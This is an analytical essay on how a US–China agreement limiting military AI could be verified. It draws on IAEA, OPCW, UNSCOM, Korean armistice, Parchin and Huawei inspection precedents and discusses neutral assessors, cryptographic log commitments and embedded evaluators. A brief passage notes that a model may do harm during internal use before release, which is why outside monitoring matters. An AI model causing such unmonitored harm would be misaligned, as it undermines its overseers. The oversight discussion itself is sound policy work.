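Rival inspectors could check the chips and cabling at a secret American or Chinese data centre. That might be enough to verify a treaty that limits the hardware itself. But if the treaty limits what the hardware computes, both governments will need another way to check the weights, code and data, because neither would let the other's engineers read them.

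## Inspectors from neutral countries and international organisations

If the United States and China will not let each other's engineers examine the weights, code and data of a secret AI program, specialists from a neutral country might be able to do so. The host has less reason to fear that a Swiss or Brazilian specialist will pass its methods to its rival's military, and the rival has less reason to suspect that specialist of covering for the host. International organisations already employ such people to inspect nuclear and chemical plants, but a military would want to know who chooses the inspectors and what prevents them from disclosing what they see.

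### How the agencies pick inspectors and how states refuse them

IAEA inspectors are employees of the agency rather than delegates of their governments. According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), the agency's head, the Director General, appoints them after the Board of Governors, a council of member states, approves their applications. The Director General then proposes each inspector to the country concerned, giving the person's name, nationality, grade and qualifications. The country has 30 days to accept or refuse, and can object at any time after that. If it objects, the Director General must propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General may take the matter to the Board.

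In 1961 these rules were only a guide for negotiators, but the agency's standard agreement of the early 1970s kept nearly the same procedure. The Additional Protocol later made it easier to get inspectors accepted, because a country that does not object within three months is considered to have accepted the inspector.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has stricter rules for hosts. It sends every member country a list of its inspectors, and the country accepts anyone it does not refuse within 30 days of acknowledging the list. A later objection takes effect only after another 30 days. Once a country has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the team. In a challenge inspection, the team may not include nationals of the accusing or accused country.

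The ban on late removals would be valuable in an AI agreement because, without it, a host could wait to see which inspectors were coming and remove the one who best understood its chips. The nationality rule would be more awkward. If China accused the United States of hiding a training run, neither Americans nor Chinese could join the team, which would exclude most of the people who have built the largest AI systems.

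OPCW inspectors monitored the destruction of American chemical weapons at secure Army depots until the last ones were destroyed in July 2023. But the Army had few secrets left to protect in weapons it was getting rid of, whereas a military would still be using the AI models under inspection.

### What binds inspectors to secrecy

The IAEA's founding statute forbids staff to take instructions from any government or to disclose secrets they learn at work. Each OPCW employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave. An employee who breaks it can be dismissed, and in a serious case the Director-General can waive their legal immunity so that a national court can try them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW is not liable for the leak, so the host bears the loss.

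Five years might be long enough to protect a training method, since AI methods go out of date quickly, but it would be far too short to protect training data that could identify an informant.

A host can reduce the risk by keeping its documents in the country. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a country keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors can read it, instead of sending it to Vienna. An AI agreement could treat code the same way, although inspectors could still pass on what they remember.

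Outsiders can steal an inspectorate's secrets even if its staff are honest. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for hacking its wireless network. An AI inspectorate that stored chip counts for every American and Chinese base would attract many more attempts. It would be safer to leave detailed records at the inspected sites and keep only conclusions at headquarters.

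### Iran's refusals

A host country can weaken an inspectorate while following the rules, as Iran did on 16 September 2023 when it withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, wrote in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, who had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". He condemned the decision but acknowledged that Iran's agreement formally permitted it. Two months later he was still calling it a "very serious blow", according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023).

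Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reported that Iran's foreign ministry described the exclusion as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, although the inspectors worked for the IAEA and not for those governments.

The next dispute began when inspectors took some pages of design information to Vienna after an inspection on 14 May 2025 at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant. They should have left the pages in the agency's workplace at the plant. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls this an oversight that the agency regretted. It returned the pages on 26 May. In August, Iran withdrew its acceptance of the two inspectors involved. The agency considered this unjustified, because the pages described part of the interior but contained nothing that compromised the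 plant's security.

The United States had bombed Fordow in the meantime, on 22 June. No public evidence links the pages to the attack, but a security service that has just lost a plant will not easily believe that a description of the plant's interior was harmless. A military would react the same way if a floor plan of its data centre went missing.

The refusal of individual inspectors soon became a minor problem. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the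 day the Board passed another resolution on Iran.

Iran let inspectors back at least once into each facility that the June 2025 attacks had not affected, according to an agency document from February 2026 reported by Newsday. New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February. Between then and early June, the agency inspected only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. By early June it could no longer say where Iran's enriched uranium was, including an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

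In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was urging Iran to take "incremental steps" to let inspectors return, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). The inspectors had still not entered the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), published by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

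An international inspectorate therefore cannot keep its access when a host and its enemies go to war, just as Russian and American inspectors could not under New START. But it can still give governments a common account of what outsiders do not know, as the IAEA has done for Iran by continuing to study satellite images and publish reports on what it cannot verify. If an AI agreement relied only on American and Chinese inspectors, each country would be more likely to publish its own version.

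An AI agreement could also limit refusals by letting a host refuse inspectors freely up to a fixed number and requiring it to keep a minimum number of accepted specialists in each subject. The minimum matters more, because a host that could refuse only five people might still refuse the only five who could read its code.

### Korea: neutrals chosen by each side

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 barred both sides from bringing in more troops or weapons than they were replacing, and set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that they complied. Under the armistice, a country counted as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea. The United Nations Command, which led the forces fighting for the South, chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, both allies of the Soviet Union.

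The commission had ten teams at fixed points of entry, five in the North and five in the South, with ten mobile teams in reserve. Half the officers in each team came from countries chosen by one side and half from countries chosen by the other, so either half could block a finding. The United Nations Command accused the Polish and Czechoslovak officers of obstructing investigations while North Korea brought in combat aircraft by other routes. In the South, the government accused the same officers of spying, and crowds demonstrated against the teams.

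In June 1956 the United Nations Command ended the inspections in the South, and the teams withdrew to the border zone. A year later the Command announced that it would no longer observe the limit on new weapons. American nuclear weapons arrived in South Korea in 1958.

If the United States and China each picked two countries for an AI inspectorate, they would risk the same deadlock. Neither could learn anything from a split verdict on a data centre. They could avoid this by adding a fifth member that both accepted, or by letting any two inspectors, whatever their nationality, refer a suspicion to the next stage.

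That fifth member would be hard to find. A country with enough AI engineers to be useful probably buys American chips or trades heavily with China, and many do both. Its position may also change. North Korea forced the Czechs out in 1993 and the Poles in 1995, after both countries had left the Soviet bloc. The Swiss and Swedish officers stayed at the border, with little left to inspect.

### Iraq: inspectors who depended on intelligence agencies

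After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its inspectors and kept paying them. It also needed help from foreign intelligence agencies, because Iraq was hiding weapons and documents. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and from the mid-1990s UNSCOM inspectors listened to Iraqi radio traffic to learn how Iraq was hiding things.

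In March 1999, The Washington Post reported that American intelligence agencies had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used it for nearly three years to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM's leaders. If that account is right, even inspectors who were loyal to the United Nations and kept every secret helped provide cover for spying.

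Saddam Hussein's fear that inspectors would expose his security apparatus was at least partly justified. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq. The targets included organisations that protected Saddam, which the inspectors had investigated for their role in hiding weapons.

UNSCOM nevertheless destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and forced Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. It probably could not have done so without intelligence from governments. An AI inspectorate looking for hidden data centres would probably need such intelligence too, since the American and Chinese governments know more about each other's bases than any international body could find out alone.

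In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors were United Nations employees. Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted tips from governments but insisted that his inspectors not pass intelligence back to them. The inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no active weapons programs before the invasion of March 2003 ended their work. American investigators later found no stockpiles either.

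The change in staffing and the one-way rule would be sensible for AI, but they would not have stopped the hidden eavesdropping, because that depended on equipment. An AI inspectorate would have to let the host examine every camera and meter, including those a friendly government donated.

### Crypto AG: a neutral supplier

Equipment from a neutral country can still serve another country's intelligence agencies. Crypto AG, a Swiss company in Zug, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments, many of which trusted it partly because Switzerland belonged to neither Cold War alliance. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, citing internal intelligence histories, that the CIA and its West German counterpart had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had weaknesses put into some of the machines so that they could read customers' messages.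 The German agency left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018.

Most employees did not know. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for about nine months, but he had no secret to confess. The host of an AI inspection could likewise interview a neutral technician, find her honest and still let her bring in a compromised device.

A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in November 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and were selling weakened machines. Ministers did not learn this until much later. A neutral government may therefore vouch for its companies in good faith while part of its own administration knows they are compromised.

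Both rivals should be able to take the monitoring equipment apart, because then it hardly matters who made it. A device for a Chinese base could come from a Swiss factory, but Chinese and American engineers should each be able to examine as many copies as they like, and the one installed at the base should be picked at random from the same batch.

### Weapon designs and the nationality of inspectors

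Nuclear inspectors sometimes have to examine bomb designs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids them to help anyone else make nuclear weapons. An inspector from any other country who studied a bomb design could take home the knowledge that the treaty is meant to contain, so governments have limited who sees such material.

In the clearest case, Libya gave up its secret nuclear program in December 2003 and handed over bomb drawings it had bought from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Only IAEA specialists from nuclear-weapon states examined them, and in January 2004 the drawings went to the United States under the agency's seal.

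In December 2002 Iraq gave the Security Council a declaration of some 12,000 pages on its weapons programs. The five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states, received the full text. The ten elected members got a version without the material that might help someone build weapons, and some of them complained.

South Africa is a weaker precedent. In March 1993 it revealed that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. The IAEA needed people who knew how bombs were made to check this account, so it added weapons experts to its team. But South Africa had already destroyed most of the design records, which left much less design information to keep from the other inspectors.

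The counterpart for AI would be to let only nationals of countries that already had comparable models examine the most sensitive code. For now, those inspectors would be mostly American and Chinese. The rule would keep advanced methods from spreading to new countries, but it would also leave those inspections to the two rivals and exclude neutral inspectors from the work for which both governments most wanted them.

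The nuclear rule worked because the experts had little to learn. An American weapons designer who studied Libya's drawings saw a bomb decades behind American ones. In AI, experts from one leading country could still learn sensitive ideas from another's newest work. A Chinese engineer who studied the latest American training code, for example, might find a method that China did not have.

Such a rule would make more sense for dangerous answers than for code. Suppose an assessor asks a military model how to make a biological weapon, to see whether it would help. The danger comes from the answer itself. A few specialists from countries that already have the knowledge could grade the answer and give a neutral assessor the grade without the instructions.

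### Assessors at a neutral site

Harack and colleagues describe a way to use human judgement without letting the assessors report what they have read. They would work at a data centre in a third country, under neutral control, with the host state and the inspecting state both monitoring the hardware, the staff and the security. In normal operation nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. A check might go like this:

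1. The host state sends the disputed material to the site, where software examines it.
2. If the software finds a problem, or the inspecting state is still not satisfied, the site's assessors take over.
3. The host approves, through a secure electronic vote, which parts of the material the assessors may see.
4. The assessors study those parts and reach a judgement.
5. Both governments receive one bit, the smallest unit of information, which here means yes or no.

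Harack and colleagues leave open how to transmit the bit. One suggestion is a flag that observers could see from far outside the building, since nobody could use it to smuggle out files.

Until the software is good enough, the assessors could do more of the work themselves. They could also look for ways to fool the software. Harack and colleagues expect people to be most useful with short documents, such as the plan for how a developer will run a model.

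Allowing only one bit per verdict tightly limits how much an assessor can leak. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, while a thousand verdicts carry only 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text. A corrupt assessor could not leak the model this way, but could leak a typical encryption key in 256 verdicts if nobody noticed that they were wrong.

The questions need as much control as the answers. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so *k* answers can distinguish 2ᵏ of them. Twenty well-chosen questions could therefore identify the number of weights in a secret model from about a million possible values. The two governments should settle the list of questions before either knows what the material contains.

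A bare verdict also leaves the inspecting state with little to go on when the answer is bad. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the host has cheated. The assessor detects 90% of violations and wrongly reports a violation in 5% of honest cases. After a report of a violation, the chance that the host really cheated is

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

A clean report is very reassuring because it lowers the probability of a violation to about 1%. An accusation raises it to only about 67%, so about one accusation in three would be false. Agreement from a second, equally accurate assessor who made mistakes independently would raise the 67% to about 97%. But two people reading the same file will often make the same mistake, so the real figure would be lower. Since neither assessor can explain the verdict, the governments also need a rule for what happens next.

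The greatest difficulty is protecting secrets after the assessors leave. A court in an assessor's home country might enforce a temporary ban on working for governments or leading AI companies, but the ban wouldn't stop assessors from sharing secrets privately. Harack and colleagues would reserve years of isolation, an extreme measure, for a crisis that could otherwise destroy an important agreement. They suggest giving assessors the most sensitive material early in their service and less sensitive work afterwards, so that they remain useful while their knowledge becomes outdated.

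Very few people with the right skills would accept years of isolation, and those who did might be unusual in ways that worried both governments. Several months of isolation, with generous pay and a limited work ban afterwards, seems more realistic. This shorter term might suit a rule about training methods better than one about intelligence sources, because training methods go out of date quickly.

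The site also has to withstand disputes between the governments involved. Each government might insist on the right to wipe or destroy every machine there if it feared an attack. That right would protect its secrets but also let it end an inconvenient inspection. Harack and colleagues suggest having sites in several countries, so that no host country can extract favours by threatening to close the only one. They acknowledge that no publicly known method can fully secure such a building against the most capable intelligence agencies.

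A military may find it harder to send secret weights abroad than to let a visitor count chips at home. The design is more plausible for a company's most advanced commercial model than for one trained on intelligence reports. If it worked for commercial models over several years, a defence ministry might at least agree to try it with a small or outdated military model.

### Who would do the work

An AI inspectorate would have to compete for staff with some of the best-paying companies in the world. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, or about 4 to 38 times as much.

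Money alone could close much of the gap. A hundred assessors, roughly the number of inspectors the OPCW has, would cost $100 million a year at $1 million each. That is a lot for an international organisation but little compared with the price of a big AI data centre. Governments may still resist paying inspectors several times as much as the organisation's head.

The inspectorate could train ordinary technicians to read serial numbers, inspect cables and test seals. It would need expensive specialists mainly to judge code and models, and perhaps a few more to decide where the technicians should look.

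The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. An AI inspectorate of 100 people with the same limit would lose about 14 each year. After 20 years it would have about 285 former assessors, each remembering some country's secrets. It would therefore have good reason to keep people longer, although a specialist who spends 15 years away from a laboratory may no longer understand the newest systems.

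Work bans would make recruitment even harder. If the inspectorate paid each departing assessor's salary during a two-year ban, it would be supporting about 28 former staff at any time, at a cost of about $28 million a year. It should probably do so, because intelligence agencies look for people who have valuable secrets and no income.

### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation instead of extra duties for the IAEA. It would start with continuous monitoring, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong or a member country asked. Inspectors would also routinely visit the most important facilities. The use of remote monitoring follows existing practice, since international inspectorates have relied on it far more than rivals inspecting each other have.

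The proposal also lets unusual computing activity trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without a government having to make an accusation. Governments hesitate to accuse a powerful country or its friends, and no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. An automatic trigger would remove the diplomatic embarrassment of accusing another country, but a false alarm could send inspectors to a secret base where no violation had occurred. The trigger would therefore have to be accurate, even though its data would be worst at secret bases.

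*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes building an International AI Agency gradually, starting with cooperation between national AI safety institutes, then developing common safeguards, monitoring compliance and finally trying out inspections of data centres. Countries without approved regulation could not import the most advanced chips. That threat might persuade many countries to accept inspectors, but it would have much less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, or on China, which is building its own supply.

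Some of the groundwork does not need an inspectorate. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. It rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. It gives a low rating to a confidential list of all the hardware in each data centre, which would require a central body with the power to demand it. Secret military programs would be among the least likely to supply such a list voluntarily.

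The most detailed rules for choosing the inspectors are in the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arguing for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. Under Article X, a majority of the new agency's Executive Council could order a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

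Both the inspected country and the country that asked for the inspection would have to approve the team. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors, who could pass on to the council only what was relevant to the treaty. Requiring both approvals would give each rival some confidence in the team, but it could leave very few candidates. Suppose the agency has 200 inspectors and each country rejects half. About 50 would remain if the rejections were unrelated, but there might be none if each country rejected the people the other liked best.

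*Article X* has no rule for a host that withdraws its approval of inspectors after the council has ordered an inspection. The OPCW's ban on removing inspectors after notice of an inspection would fill that gap. The treaty could also require rival countries to maintain a pool of at least, say, 30 inspectors whom both have approved, including several who can read code. The United States and China would be unlikely to find 30 such people in the 24 hours after an accusation if they could not find them in peacetime.

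## The host country's own inspectors under international supervision

If the United States and China could not agree on 30 foreign specialists, the host country's own cleared staff could carry out the inspections. International supervisors would choose the sites and samples, set the procedure, seal the equipment and check the results. Little classified information would leak, but the other country would have to rely on people who work for the government it suspects.

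At a classified data centre, a check might go like this:

1. The two governments agree on a list of chips, the question and the form of the answer.
2. The host gives the outsiders a cryptographic commitment to its usage logs. This is a short code computed from the logs, which reveals nothing about them but will no longer match if the host changes them.
3. The outsiders choose which chips and jobs to check.
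4. The host's cleared staff examine them, following written steps, while the outsiders watch as much as the host will let them see.
5. The staff put a second copy of the evidence in a container that both governments seal.
6. The outsiders receive the result, with any unclassified evidence that supports it.

### Iranian samplers at Parchin

The IAEA used host staff in a similar way in September 2015 at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. The agency had information that Iran had installed a large cylinder there in 2000, designed to contain the detonation of up to 70 kilograms of high explosives, and then put up a building around it. Weapons engineers can use such a chamber to test how explosives would compress the core of a nuclear bomb.

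The agency asked for access in February 2012, but Iran kept it out for more than three and a half years. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), satellite images from that period appeared to show that workers had covered the main building, replaced or refurbished its outer walls and replaced part of the roof. The images also appeared to show that workers had demolished five other structures and scraped the ground over a wide area, and that large amounts of liquid had run out of the main building.

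In July 2015, when Iran reached its nuclear deal with six world powers, it also agreed with the IAEA on a confidential arrangement for Parchin. Daily Sabah (2015) reported that the Associated Press (AP) had seen a draft under which Iranian experts would do the sampling, which the agency's own experts usually do. Critics objected that Iran would be inspecting itself. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, replied in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin* (2015) that this misrepresented the plan. He said he was legally obliged to keep the arrangement confidential, as he was with hundreds of others.

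The Iranians wiped surfaces inside the site to collect dust, and the IAEA took the samples to Vienna for analysis. Tero Varjoranta, who ran the agency's inspections, said in an AP report carried by the blog Uskowi on Iran (2015) that video and still cameras recorded the sampling and GPS equipment tracked it. He also said that the agency had to agree to each sampling spot, the Iranians had to follow the procedure step by step, and other experts reviewed the process.

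Accounts differ on whether any IAEA inspector was present for the sampling at Parchin. An Iranian spokesman denied it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015), and the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* also describes inspectors directing the work without being present. But Western diplomats had told Reuters (2015) that IAEA experts at Parchin would oversee the sampling. In *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, Amano (2015) vouched for the samples and said the agency had monitored the process, which does not settle whether inspectors were there.

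Amano visited the building himself on 20 September and found it empty, with signs of recent renovation. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. According to the IAEA, the samples contained none of the explosive compounds or ingredients that long-term storage would have left. New satellite images supported earlier signs of a large cylinder at the site in the summer of 2000. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building. It also found two particles of natural uranium that appeared to be chemically processed, but these were too few to show that nuclear material had been used there. It judged that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened.

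The samples that Iranian staff supplied counted against Iran's own account, which is some evidence that the supervision worked. However, a clean-up thorough enough to remove the traces of weapons tests could also have removed the traces of stored chemicals.

Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, knew of no other case in which the agency had let a country suspected of seeking nuclear weapons take its own samples. Amano pointed out that the agency sometimes let governments' representatives help with its work. Both men may have been right, because Heinonen was talking only about countries under suspicion. FDD (2017), a monograph from a Washington research group critical of the nuclear deal, argued that the sampling rules were inadequate, left the issue unresolved and made it harder for the IAEA to go back.

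The inspection settled little, as its critics said, but probably more because of the delay than because Iranians took the samples. A foreign inspector wiping the same renovated walls would have found much the same thing. The cameras could show where an Iranian technician wiped, but not what had been on the floor in 2003, the last year Iran was thought to have used the chamber.

A military could delete the records of a training run far faster than Iran rebuilt the site at Parchin, so it should hand over cryptographic commitments to its logs routinely, say, every day, rather than only after someone accuses it.

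### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

At Parchin, the government under suspicion employed the samplers and had full authority over them. Britain split that authority with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to look for security weaknesses in equipment for British phone and broadband networks. Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff. The British government vetted the staff to the same level as its own intelligence officers and had the final say over which products they examined.

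In 2013 a parliamentary committee called the centre a "self-policing arrangement" and recommended that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, employ its staff instead (UK Government, 2013). The government's own review decided that Huawei should keep employing them. According to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), this was the best way to keep full access to Huawei's equipment, code and engineers. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with its hundreds of suppliers would also have been an obstacle for outsiders.

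The review strengthened the supervision instead. GCHQ, which could already block recruits through vetting, would now also lead the selection of senior staff. An Oversight Board began work in 2014 with a GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy. The board tried to work by consensus, but GCHQ could decide if the members disagreed. Each year the board commissioned auditors from Ernst & Young, who held the same high clearance as the centre's staff, to check that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

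In 2018 the centre's staff, though employed by Huawei, evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The oversight board found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. British officials did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. All the board's members, including those from Huawei, agreed on the report.

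The centre had more trouble showing that it was examining the right code. Source code has to be converted into the program that runs on a machine, so the centre tried to convert Huawei's source code itself and compare the result with the version Huawei had made in China. Huawei's methods were so disorderly that in 2018 the board could not be confident that the code in Banbury was the code running in British networks. Two years later Huawei had supplied eight product versions that passed this test. An assessor testing a military AI model would have the same difficulty confirming that it was the one in use.

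An inspected organisation can also hinder an inspection without asking anyone to lie. In 2020 the hardware for six of the centre's nine requests arrived late, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Auditors had reported late deliveries in earlier years too. The board was satisfied that these delays did no harm, but it was more worried about a contractual matter that had limited the government's choice of products for the centre to examine. An AI agreement should treat a missed deadline for access as a breach in itself, since a host could otherwise present every delay as bad luck.

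Huawei lost its place in British 5G networks despite the centre's work. In 2020 the United States tightened its export rules against the company, and British officials decided they could no longer give enough assurance about some of its products. Operators must remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). The government has since closed the Oversight Board and replaced it with arrangements inside a ministry, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

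Even so, people on Huawei's payroll reported things that hurt the company, year after year. They had good reason to be candid, because Britain could withdraw their clearances, they lived under British law, and Huawei needed British officials to tolerate its equipment. A Pentagon employee reporting to China on a Pentagon program would have none of these reasons.

China could not vet Pentagon staff, but it could have some say in choosing the inspectors. The United States might propose 60 cleared engineers, let China strike out 20, and pick a team at random from the rest for each check. A list of their names would be very useful to Chinese intelligence, so American security officers would probably want to withhold the names and describe only each person's experience, which would leave China knowing less about the people it was accepting.

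### Government testers and embedded evaluators

The United States already has people who could do some of this work. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for abilities that matter to national security. On 5 May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often weaken or remove a model's safeguards for these tests so that testers can see what it can do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified environments.

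NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, did not identify which testers hold clearances. Some almost certainly do, because working in a classified environment normally requires one. But these agreements concern commercial models, and there is no public sign that CAISI examines models the military has trained on its own secrets. As a Commerce Department office, CAISI would need the Pentagon's cooperation to do so. China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, was founded in 2025 as a network of research institutions and has no known role in checking military systems.

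Technology companies committed to giving private evaluators a larger role in September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

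An evaluator stationed on site can check things that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model may do harm during internal use, long before release, and that much depends on how the company monitors it. Apollo hopes to do this work, so it stands to gain from the argument, but the reasoning is sound and applies even more to the military, which may never release its models.

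The companies have been slow to provide the access they promised. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of employee-level access. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. There is no public evidence that any of these arrangements includes clearance for classified work. Individual evaluators may hold clearances from other jobs, but they still could not enter a military program without a need to know.

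The companies and evaluators have also argued about secrecy, much as governments would. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes proposals to have company employees watch embedded evaluators and to stop evaluators from serving two companies at once. Some contracts forbid evaluators to publish confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had previously worked with could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removed confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts.

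OpenAI's rule would be useful in an inspection agreement because if a host deleted part of its own inspectors' report, the rival would at least know something was missing and could ask for another check.

### When a government orders its staff to lie

The main objection to this arrangement is that a government can tell its own inspectors what to find. The Soviet Union organised a similar deception on a large scale. It joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, the staff gave them cover stories. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head at the time, moved to the United States in 1992 and described how he had helped organise the deception. If the inspectors had been Soviet staff, the government could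 have ordered them to file false reports and would not have needed the cover stories.

Random selection makes a lie harder to prepare. The host does not know in advance which racks or jobs it will have to explain, so it has to falsify nearly all of them or rely on luck. The host may suspect that the outsiders are picking particular racks to spy on, so the two sides can choose together. Suppose there are 400 racks. Each government writes down a number in secret, and they reveal the numbers at the same moment. If the numbers are 731 and 288, they add up to 1,019, which leaves a remainder of 219 when divided by 400, so the staff check rack 219. As long as one side picks its number at random from a wide enough range, the other cannot steer the result.

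The host's staff can still lie about what they find in rack 219, so they should bring back evidence that the outsiders can check for themselves, such as a log entry that matches the host's earlier commitment, and rely as little as possible on personal judgement. Photographs and video are weaker evidence than they were at Parchin, because AI can now fabricate them convincingly. Any cameras would have to be ones whose output the outsiders can trust.

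Duplicate samples also help, but against a narrower range of cheating. If two laboratories analyse the same dust, or two teams repeat the same stretch of training, a difference between their results can expose an error or a substitution. But the results may match if both teams belong to the same defence ministry and are ordered to falsify them, or if the site was scrubbed before either sample was taken.

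The sealed copy at the site may be the more valuable duplicate. The two governments could agree to open it after, say, five years, provided it held no intelligence files. An official who signed a false report would then risk being found out later. The host could still refuse to open it, but the refusal would itself be a warning sign.

These measures rely on seals, arithmetic and the outsiders' ability to notice tampering rather than on independent courts or a free press in the host state, so they could work about as well in China as in the United States.

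### Whistleblowers and personal liability

A false report also works only if everyone who knows it is false stays silent, which is much more likely when speaking up is dangerous. In a hypothetical case, 40 people know about a forbidden run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the total falls to about 4%.

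Insiders have exposed secret weapons work before. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and told officials about the program, which is largely why the visitors of 1991 were so suspicious. In 1992 the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed in a Moscow newspaper that his country had secretly developed new nerve agents while negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The authorities arrested him but dropped the case in 1994 after protests at home and abroad. Pasechnik had to leave the country before he could speak out, but Mirzayanov could stay because Russia by then had newspapers that would print such a story and a government that cared about the protests.

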